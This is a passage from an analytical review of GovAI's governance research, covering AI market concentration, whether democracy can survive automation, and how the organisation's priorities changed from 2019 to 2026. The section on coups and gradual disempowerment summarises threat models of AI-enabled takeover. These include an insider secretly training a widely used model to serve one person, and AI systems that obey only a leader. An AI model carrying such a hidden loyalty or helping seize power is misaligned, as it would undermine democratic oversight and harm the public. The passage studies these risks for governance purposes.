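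They reasoned that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as training gets more expensive. A rough formula is:

number of firms ≈ *M*/*F*

Here *M* is what all the developers together earn above their running costs, and *F* is what each must spend to stay at the frontier. If *M* is $12 billion and *F* is $1 billion, there is room for 12 firms. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems had roughly tripled every year. If *F* triples each year and *M* only doubles, there is room for eight firms after one year and five after two. If *M* also triples, there is still room for 12. The market becomes more concentrated under this argument only if costs grow faster than expected profits, and Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear which would grow faster.

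User feedback, which the agenda also stressed, is a weaker force. A search engine or social network improves as more people join, but one ChatGPT user gains little directly from another. Conversations provide training data, though Korinek and Vipra did not think this was the main source of better models. They also cited work by the economist Joshua Gans, which shows that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from additional data if the data's value falls off quickly enough.

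Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, may be more important. A company that controls an essential input can withhold it from competitors or charge them more. Google makes its own AI chips, trains models on data from its own services and puts the models into Gmail. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that once Microsoft had competing models, it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI.

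Integration can also lower prices. If a model developer and a software company each add their own markup, customers pay both, whereas a combined firm may earn more by charging less and selling more. Regulators therefore can't treat every merger as harmful. They also have to examine deals that aren't mergers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a license, which left little of Inflection to acquire.

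### Imitation and price cuts

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over all other models. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. But the original GPT-4 was a fixed standard, and fewer developers were at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four.

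The ranking used Elo scores, which chess players also use. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, it should win a comparison with probability:

*P* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>)

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users would be expected to prefer its answer about 55 percent of the time. The lead had changed hands that year, with Anthropic briefly on top in March and Google in August. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

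OpenAI also cut its price for generating a given amount of text by 92 percent between March 2023 and late 2024, equivalent to halving it about every five and a half months. Some observers thought that developers were barely covering their running costs.

The market for generative AI can be concentrated even when competing products are close in quality. OpenAI's technical lead was small, but at the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, compared with 7 percent for Google. Customers may stay with a product out of habit, or because a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second one.

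Developers were still copying one another quickly in 2026. Open-weight models, some of the strongest of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. The ranking from 2024 did not last, since Anthropic was fourth in it less than two years before investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion.

This is good evidence against an early monopoly, but it doesn't refute the argument about costs. In what economists call Bertrand competition, firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of running the model. Customers benefit, but developers can't recover what they spent on training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and competitors match it after six months, its developer has about six months to earn the money back. A developer that can't needs investors willing to keep funding it, or a parent company with another source of profit.

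In many digital platform markets, firms lost money for years before one or a few survived and raised prices. Korinek and Vipra thought AI could follow the same path. Low prices today are compatible with that, since they may drive out weaker firms. A better sign of lasting competition would be several independent developers that could pay for their next model out of their own profits.

Concentration may also be greater at another stage of production. Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics chips, according to one estimate from early 2024. A chip supplier in that position can take much of AI developers' income and influence which of them can grow, even if ten developers compete on equal terms.

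### Regulating a market that could become a monopoly

Vipra and Korinek wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to new entrants, for example by stopping a leading developer from using predatory pricing or favoring its own products. They wanted other regulators to treat the most advanced developers somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access. The access rules are important because a business that could not use the leading model might be unable to compete with one that could.

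Korinek and Vipra later matched remedies to the causes of concentration. Governments could require firms to share data, although this would conflict with privacy law. Common technical standards would make it easier for businesses to switch models. They also suggested making developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, to stop one laboratory from using its best model to pull further ahead.

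These remedies can make AI more dangerous. Publishing research also helps careless developers, and Korinek and Vipra accepted that safety may have to take priority over competition if models pose severe risks. A monopolist has less reason to rush and would bear more of the losses from an accident. But concentration also creates risks. If ten hospitals use the same AI system, and it has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, there is a 1 percent chance each day that all ten lose it at once. If they used ten unrelated systems with the same failure rate, all ten systems would almost never fail on the same day.

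Korinek and Vipra's largest claim is that if developers built AI that could do any mental work, the market for AI could become the whole economy, and the AI's owners would probably gain an "unprecedented accumulation of power". Their economic analysis supports only the claim about the market. A company that dominates an economy still operates under a government with police, courts and an army, so whether its owners gain that power depends on who controls the government.

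### Why elites might stop accepting democracy

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thought that democracy would probably recede over the next several centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small states in ancient Greece came close to proper democracy, but it died out there after a couple of centuries. Witch-hunting in Europe also rose and almost vanished within about two hundred years, whereas Christianity and Islam have kept their hold for much longer.

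Garfinkel estimated that there was something like a four in five chance that, in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies, assuming that people and states still existed. A simple rule of thumb gives a similar answer. If someone observes a trend at a random point in its life and it has already lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is:

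*T*/(*T* + *t*)

With *T* at 200 years, democracy's rise has about a 17 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years. But it has an 80 percent chance of lasting another 50 years, so the historical record alone is a weak reason to expect democracy to fail soon. A reader suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had counted how often such trends reverse, since a few examples don't show what usually happens. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of historical trends.

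Garfinkel's other argument, about causes, draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, but give in if they fear voters less or fear an uprising more. Garfinkel thought industrialization had caused both changes. Farmland can be divided among farmers, but dividing a car factory ruins it, and the factory's owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, people moved to cities, where they could organize more easily, and governments needed them as soldiers.

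The logic fits into one inequality. Elites accept democracy if:

*D* < *p* × *R*

*D* is the share of their wealth that elites expect voters to take, *R* is the share they would lose in a successful uprising, and *p* is the chance that refusing democracy leads to one. Suppose *D* is 15 percent, *R* is 80 percent and *p* is 25 percent. Refusing has an expected cost of 20 percent, which is more than *D*, so elites concede. If automated police cut *p* to 5 percent, the expected cost drops to 4 percent, and elites no longer have a reason to concede.

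Garfinkel expected full automation to weaken the public's bargaining power. If nobody needed workers or soldiers, striking or refusing to serve in the army would be useless. Voters might also demand more, because most people would depend on welfare while the rich lived on investments they had done nothing to earn. He described the present as a period between industrialization and widespread automation with unusually good conditions for democracy.

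The argument rests on four premises:

- Elites accepted democracy largely because of material pressure.
- Machines will eventually do nearly all economic and military work better or more cheaply than people.
- A small group will control those machines.
- Existing democratic institutions will not survive without the pressure that helped create them.

Garfinkel qualified the first premise, writing that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases on its own. Whether the third premise holds depends partly on political choices. Voters who still have power could use it to secure public ownership of AI, as Huang and Manning proposed, or to limit what the police and army may automate.

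### Institutions that outlast their causes

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The theory explains why elites conceded elections, but abolishing elections requires many people to break the law together, and any who hesitate can expose the rest. The rich also have reasons to keep independent courts, since a dictator can take their property too. In democracies, retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet governments compete for their votes and are reluctant to cut their pensions.

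Institutions can protect people with little economic or military value, but they rely on judges, officials and soldiers to do so. Dafoe warned in the 2018 agenda that autonomous weapons would leave no soldier to refuse an order. If AI replaced officials as well, a president might be able to defy a court with the help of only a few technicians. Automation inside the state may therefore threaten democracy more than automation in factories and offices, even if it puts far fewer people out of work.

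Countries that depend on natural resources offer a rough test, because an oil-rich government can earn a large income without much help from most of its citizens, just as a government could with automated industry. Several Gulf monarchies use oil money to pay for extensive benefits and allow little political competition. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it found oil, and Botswana has held competitive elections for decades while relying heavily on diamonds. Both had elected governments before the money arrived, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or the wealth comes first.

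Neither country fully tests Garfinkel's argument. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the country needs them as nurses, builders and soldiers. The two countries show that a government can have a large independent income and stay democratic, but not that it could do so if it needed almost none of its citizens' work.

Growth may also give the rich less to fear from voters, because a fixed payment to everyone takes a smaller share of a larger economy. Bostrom and colleagues reason similarly about generosity. But if voters wanted equality rather than a fixed standard of living, the rich would have as much to fear as before, or more.

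### Dafoe's handbook chapter

In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe placed democracy's dependence on labor among a wider group of risks he called "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". A falling labor share and job markets where a few people earn most of the money could weaken the relative equality that democracy relies on. AI that filters what people read could increase polarization and make manipulation easier. These shocks could discredit the existing order and help radical movements. A government that then turned totalitarian would have surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons to keep itself in power.

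Garfinkel described how elites' incentives might change over centuries, but his argument leaves out turbulence. Dafoe described how a democracy could break down in a crisis before most work was automated. He also pointed out that people who expect to lose from a new technology often resist it, which has led to anything from minor regulations to revolutions. Such resistance might protect workers while they still have leverage, or it might create a crisis that an authoritarian could exploit.

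Dafoe agreed with Garfinkel about the underlying cause. He wrote that the technology of the past two centuries was good for workers and liberal institutions, arguably because it worked best when combined with them, both in the economy and in war. He added that this might not continue. He presented such claims as hypotheses, and the overview doesn't test them.

He also compared controlling AI to controlling corporations, armies and political parties, an older problem that societies have only partly solved, as military coups show. If AI makes one of these organizations much stronger, both the organization and its AI may become harder to control.

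*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern but not strong enough to dominate. AGI could push a country out of the corridor toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much control, or toward an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy because private groups with AGI have become so capable. A policy that guards only against despotism, such as forbidding the government to use advanced AI, could make an absent Leviathan more likely.

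### A lead in automated AI research

Either outcome could arrive much faster if AI took over the work of improving AI, which Korinek and Vipra called an "intelligence feedback loop". A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra thought the leader might eventually get far enough ahead to dominate the market, as long as progress did not become difficult too quickly.

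The loop need not increase the leader's advantage in time. If two laboratories follow the same path and one starts six months later, it stays six months behind, because its own models speed up its work in the same way. But those six months become more valuable as progress accelerates. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every *d* months, then:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2<sup>lag/*d*</sup>

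If capabilities double every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time shrinks to two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. For a while, that might be enough to win a cyber conflict or take over most of a market, even though the follower will reach the same level six months later. The leader could also extend its lead by buying up chips, hiring the follower's staff or keeping its best model for itself.

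A company with such a lead would still have to deal with its government. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organization with no formal role in GovAI, considers whether an AGI project could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. It rates a private company as the least likely to do so, because the company's own government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor the company. A government-led project would not face that check. Nationalizing a laboratory to limit its owners' power could therefore give the government even more power than the owners would have had.

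A company may automate its research internally long before it releases a product, and governments can't respond to automation they don't know about. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publish information about how far they have automated their research. It also recommends that Congress require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Whistleblower protection is useful only if people are there to notice problems, so it should come before AI has replaced most of the researchers.

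Disclosure would also be safer than the research sharing that Korinek and Vipra suggested, because regulators can learn how quickly a laboratory is advancing without learning how to copy it. But disclosure only gives a government time to respond to the laboratory's lead. It does not reduce that lead, and it offers little protection if the government itself is the threat.

### Coups and gradual disempowerment

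Two 2025 works from outside GovAI describe more precisely how people could lose power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside a laboratory might secretly train a widely used model to serve one person. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

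In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warned that rapid AI progress could compress decades of technological change into a few years, too fast for democratic institutions to adapt. This is a serious problem for the argument from institutional persistence. Norway had time to decide how to manage its oil, but if a parliament takes three years to pass a law on military AI, the army might install the systems before the law passes.

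A coup carried out with AI is misuse by someone with lawful access to it, whereas much of GovAI's recent work on threats concerns outsiders. In 2025 its threat modeling team studied bioterrorism and planned to publish work on attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime and chemical attacks. A filter that refuses dangerous requests may stop a terrorist, but not an executive who can switch it off. Precautions against a coup are more like those a bank takes against its own managers, such as requiring several people to approve a major change and letting outsiders inspect the records.

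*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose power without anyone conspiring to take it. Its co-authors include Krueger, who criticized dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. As AI replaces people in them, that dependence weakens. Competition pushes companies to automate decisions, and their profits then help fund politicians who favor more automation.

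David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy arose from competitive pressure between nations, not from moral enlightenment. Garfinkel's explanation relies more on conflict within a country between elites and everyone else. In his scenario, elites lose their reasons to share power, so a few people still govern. Under gradual disempowerment, elites could lose control too, because a ruler who refused to hand decisions to AI might fall behind one who handed them over.

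The mechanism is plausible, but the argument depends on people failing to use the votes, property and legal authority they still have. Competition makes that failure more likely but not certain. Governments have long banned some profitable activities, and a country well ahead of its rivals can give up some efficiency without losing its lead. The argument is strongest for armed forces and export industries, where falling behind does serious harm, and weaker for courts and elections, where a slower human process puts a country at little disadvantage.

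GovAI's annual report for 2025 does not list concentrated power among its six main areas of research, which range from risk management to the economics of AI. For 2026, GovAI planned to expand into research on how states use AI, including for military purposes, and on the effects of automating AI research. Work on either subject could cover the dangers that Davidson and Kulveit and their colleagues describe, but it might not. A study of military AI may be mainly about rival countries, and GovAI noted that its researchers' priorities might change substantially during the year.

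## How GovAI's research priorities changed from 2018 to 2026

GovAI's annual reports, job advertisements and mission statements show how its priorities have changed since the 2018 agenda.

In *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, an advertisement for a training program, GovAI wrote that its mission of helping decision-makers navigate the transition to advanced AI had "stayed the same throughout". This is true of its intended audience, because the Centre already meant to advise decision-makers when it was part of Oxford. But its focus then was on "the political challenges arising from transformative AI", according to GovAI's *About us*. GovAI now describes most of its work as being about what general-purpose AI means for security and the economy.

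### Publications in 2019 and 2025

A count of publications gives a rough idea of how much GovAI's subjects changed. It covers the 13 papers and reports that GovAI listed for 2019 and the 28 it listed for 2025, each assigned to one subject based on the main question in its title or summary. The count leaves out op-eds and other short pieces, and papers that GovAI listed separately in 2019 as the work of affiliates.

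| Subject | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political control of AI: states, institutions and agreements | 6 | 0 |
| Evidence about risks and threats | 3 | 5 |
| The economy, jobs and sharing AI's benefits | 2 | 3 |
| Opinions of the public and officials | 2 | 2 |
| AI agents | 0 | 7 |
| How AI companies manage risk | 0 | 4 |
| Regulation of AI developers | 0 | 4 |
| Computing power and AI progress | 0 | 3 |
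| **Total** | **13** | **28** |

Nearly half of GovAI's 2019 publications were about who would control AI and how states or institutions could manage it. They included Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attack and defense, a paper on whether AI governance needs a central international organization, and Jade Leung's doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed as those technologies developed. None of GovAI's 2025 publications was mainly about this subject, even though there were twice as many as in 2019.

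Two of the 2025 publications could reasonably go in the first row. One is about sharing AI's benefits between countries, and the other compares data center costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Moving both would raise the 2025 figure to two, still a third of the 2019 figure. If the count includes the shorter pieces, political control accounts for 11 of 21 items in 2019 and 2 of 36 in 2025.

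The table understates GovAI's economic work because much of it appears in short pieces. Four of the eight short pieces that GovAI listed for 2025 are about jobs or sharing the gains from AI. The table also gives a paper with 44 authors the same weight as a report by one person, so it shows the range of subjects better than the effort spent on them.

### From broad surveys to specific decisions

GovAI divided its 2025 research into six workstreams: risk management, threat modeling, US policy, economics, regulation and AI agents. The first two gained their own teams that year.

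The risk management team studied the policies AI companies write to keep the risks from their models acceptable, including how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own policy. Another paper raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model.

The threat modeling team tried to turn tests of AI models into estimates of harm. Luca Righetti, who started the team, estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

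These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how bad an epidemic would be as well as on what AI can do. The eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar medians, but all were very uncertain.

GovAI was already interested in such threats in 2018, when it helped prepare a widely covered report on malicious uses of AI. That report surveyed many kinds of attack and suggested ways to forecast and prevent them. Righetti's estimate is narrower but easier to use, because a government or company can compare the estimated 12,000 deaths a year with the cost of a safeguard.

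The research for American policymakers was similarly specific. Amelia Michael compared the costs of building and running a large data center in the United States and the UAE and found them about equal. If she is right, American companies are interested in the UAE for some other reason, such as subsidies or protection against delays at home. She called her estimates provisional because the UAE had no data center of that size yet.

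In the economics workstream, a randomized trial found that AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. This is good evidence that AI can help with those tasks, but it does not show whether law firms will hire fewer people.

Researchers working on regulation forecast how many AI models would exceed various amounts of training computation by 2028. A government that wants to regulate models above a certain size needs such a forecast to estimate how many developers a rule would cover. The work on agents included Chan's proposal for shared infrastructure and his analysis of when European law may require labels on what agents do.

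### Resilience in the plans for 2026

For 2026, GovAI planned to expand into four more areas: AI resilience, government and military use of AI, the effects of automating AI research, and ways AI could increase innovation and growth. It defined resilience as "increasing society's ability to handle negative impacts from AI". This definition covers what Bernardi and colleagues separately called adaptation and resilience.

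The idea was already present in one of the publications GovAI listed for 2018, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas. The paper argued that research on existential risk concentrated too much on hazards and should also consider what makes people vulnerable and exposed to them. Helen Toner, who proposed the "adaptation buffer", sits on GovAI's board.

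So far there is little sign of a separate resilience program. GovAI's current list of eight focus areas has a heading for military and government adoption of AI but none for resilience. The closest match is a question under threat modeling about how AI progress and adoption could reduce risks. In July 2026, *Research Scholar* (2026), GovAI's advertisement for one-year research posts, included society's resilience only among other topics that applicants could pursue. Neither the list nor the advertisement pointed to a publication on resilience.

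The closest work to resilience research in 2026 is Manning and Aguirre's study of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. A draft of the study already existed in 2025, so it did not result from GovAI's new plan for more economic research on what makes workers resilient.

GovAI may have to delay work on a new subject until it has someone to lead it. It expected its research team of 17 to grow by 25 to 50 percent in 2026, which would add only about four to eight people. They would have to cover the new areas while the existing workstreams also grew.

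### Why the priorities changed

AI became an urgent policy question after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the report for 2023, GovAI's director, Garfinkel, called the present a moment "for which we have been preparing for years". Much of GovAI's later work would have made little sense before ChatGPT. In 2019, researchers could not study how companies should comply with the EU's AI Act, because the law did not exist. The risk management team expected to spend much of its time in 2026 on new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

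This explains the work on regulation and company policies well, but not why GovAI published less on international institutions. Governments also began to hold AI summits, including at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025, which gave researchers interested in international cooperation more to study.

Changes in staff help explain that decline. Dafoe was an author of six of the 13 publications from 2019 but of none on GovAI's list for 2025. He kept working on conflict between states after he left for DeepMind, for example in his 2024 paper with Bressler and Trager, so some of GovAI's research on the subject seems to have moved with him.

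A few people also account for much of the newer research. Alan Chan is an author of six of the seven publications on agents. Sam Manning is an author of all three publications on the economy and all four of the related short pieces. Researchers in these longer-term posts have "substantial autonomy in selecting projects", according to *Research Fellow*, another GovAI job advertisement. One new researcher with that much freedom can noticeably change what a small organization publishes.

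But GovAI also hires people to work on subjects it has already chosen. In its report for 2024, GovAI listed new teams for threat assessment and risk management among its plans for 2025. And Garfinkel and Anderljung, both at the Centre by 2019, led the very different research of 2025, so staff turnover can't be the whole explanation.

Dafoe took the DeepMind job in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so comparing 2019 with 2025 cannot show which event mattered more.

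There is also good evidence that governments and companies wanted practical advice. Garfinkel wrote that in 2025 his researchers received a growing number of requests from AI companies drafting safety policies and government bodies drafting public policy. Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair, and GovAI lent staff to the OECD and the UK's technology department. Before its move to London, GovAI said in a job advertisement, *Research Fellows*, that its researchers had played a substantial role in informing Britain's approach to AI regulation.

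Such requests may have influenced the choice of subjects. Companies probably ask about things they can do themselves, such as testing a model or setting a threshold, and ministries ask about their own laws. International bodies that don't exist yet can't request research, so a group that answers more requests may spend less time on new institutions unless it deliberately sets time aside for them.

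The evidence that funders influenced the change is much weaker. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded both the early and the recent research. Its priorities may have changed in between, but GovAI's annual reports do not suggest that it asked for research on different subjects.

In 2018, GovAI worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang on a $250,000 grant from a fund for AI ethics and governance. Two of the 13 publications in 2019 were Zhang and Dafoe's surveys of American opinion. This is the closest match between a grant and a research subject, though GovAI did not state that the grant paid for the surveys.

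GovAI's advisory work departed less from its past than its new research subjects did, because Dafoe's 2020 essay had already stressed the value of experts with access to decision-makers.

### Causes of risk and protection from harm

Adaptation did not replace the structural view, because the structural view concerns what produces a risk, while adaptation concerns how to reduce the harm once a capability exists. Suppose two companies rush to release models that can find security flaws because each fears the other will be first. A law requiring both to test their models for longer would ease the pressure to rush. A hospital that installs security updates faster is safer whether or not the law passes.

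Risk management, regulation and evidence about threats account for 13 of GovAI's 28 publications in 2025, so adaptation was not its main interest that year either. Most of these 13 are about the most capable models and their developers, not about how everyone else could cope. Several of the papers on agents count as adaptation because they propose protections outside the AI systems.

Some of the research on companies and regulation is also structural, even if GovAI doesn't use the word. The paper on safeguards that depend on competitors is about incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested rules that bind every developer as a way to protect careful firms that would otherwise lose out. So GovAI gave structural remedies within a country or the EU more attention in 2025 than in 2019.

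GovAI gave less attention to international solutions. In 2019, Peter Cihon studied how international standards could spread safer practices, and warned that leading AI laboratories were not participating in the work of the main standards bodies. Cullen O'Keefe proposed legal tools for making agreements that would still work after a turbulent transition to advanced AI. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued for a politically neutral center for basic AI research. The 2025 list has no direct successor to any of this work.

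GovAI's work for American policymakers that year included export promotion, and for 2026 it planned research on American competitiveness in AI. Researchers on such topics mostly take the rivalry between states as given and study how one of them can do well. Fischer's neutral center, by contrast, was meant to give countries a place to do research together.

GovAI's recruitment changed in a similar way. In 2025, its *Research Scholar* advertisement listed international governance as an area of interest. The corresponding questions in the 2026 advertisement were about how states compete in AI, how effective their strategies are, and how geopolitics shapes AI's development and governance.

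GovAI still studies international cooperation, and its current focus areas include the question of which forms are viable. In 2025 it published a short piece on what would count as success for the Paris summit. It and the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, also held a private discussion that considered whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China.

Some of this work now takes place in other organizations. Alumni of GovAI's programs founded the Safe AI Forum, which holds international dialogues on AI safety. GovAI also did early research on "cooperative AI", which studies how AI systems and people can work together. According to another version of GovAI's *Research Scholar* advertisement, this research led to a separate $15 million foundation. GovAI now offers a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding, provided by partner funders, to people who want to start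 new organizations or projects in AI governance and safety.

A decline in GovAI's publications therefore doesn't mean that the field lost interest in international remedies. But a forum or a foundation can only help governments prepare the kind of agreement that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for, not enforce it.
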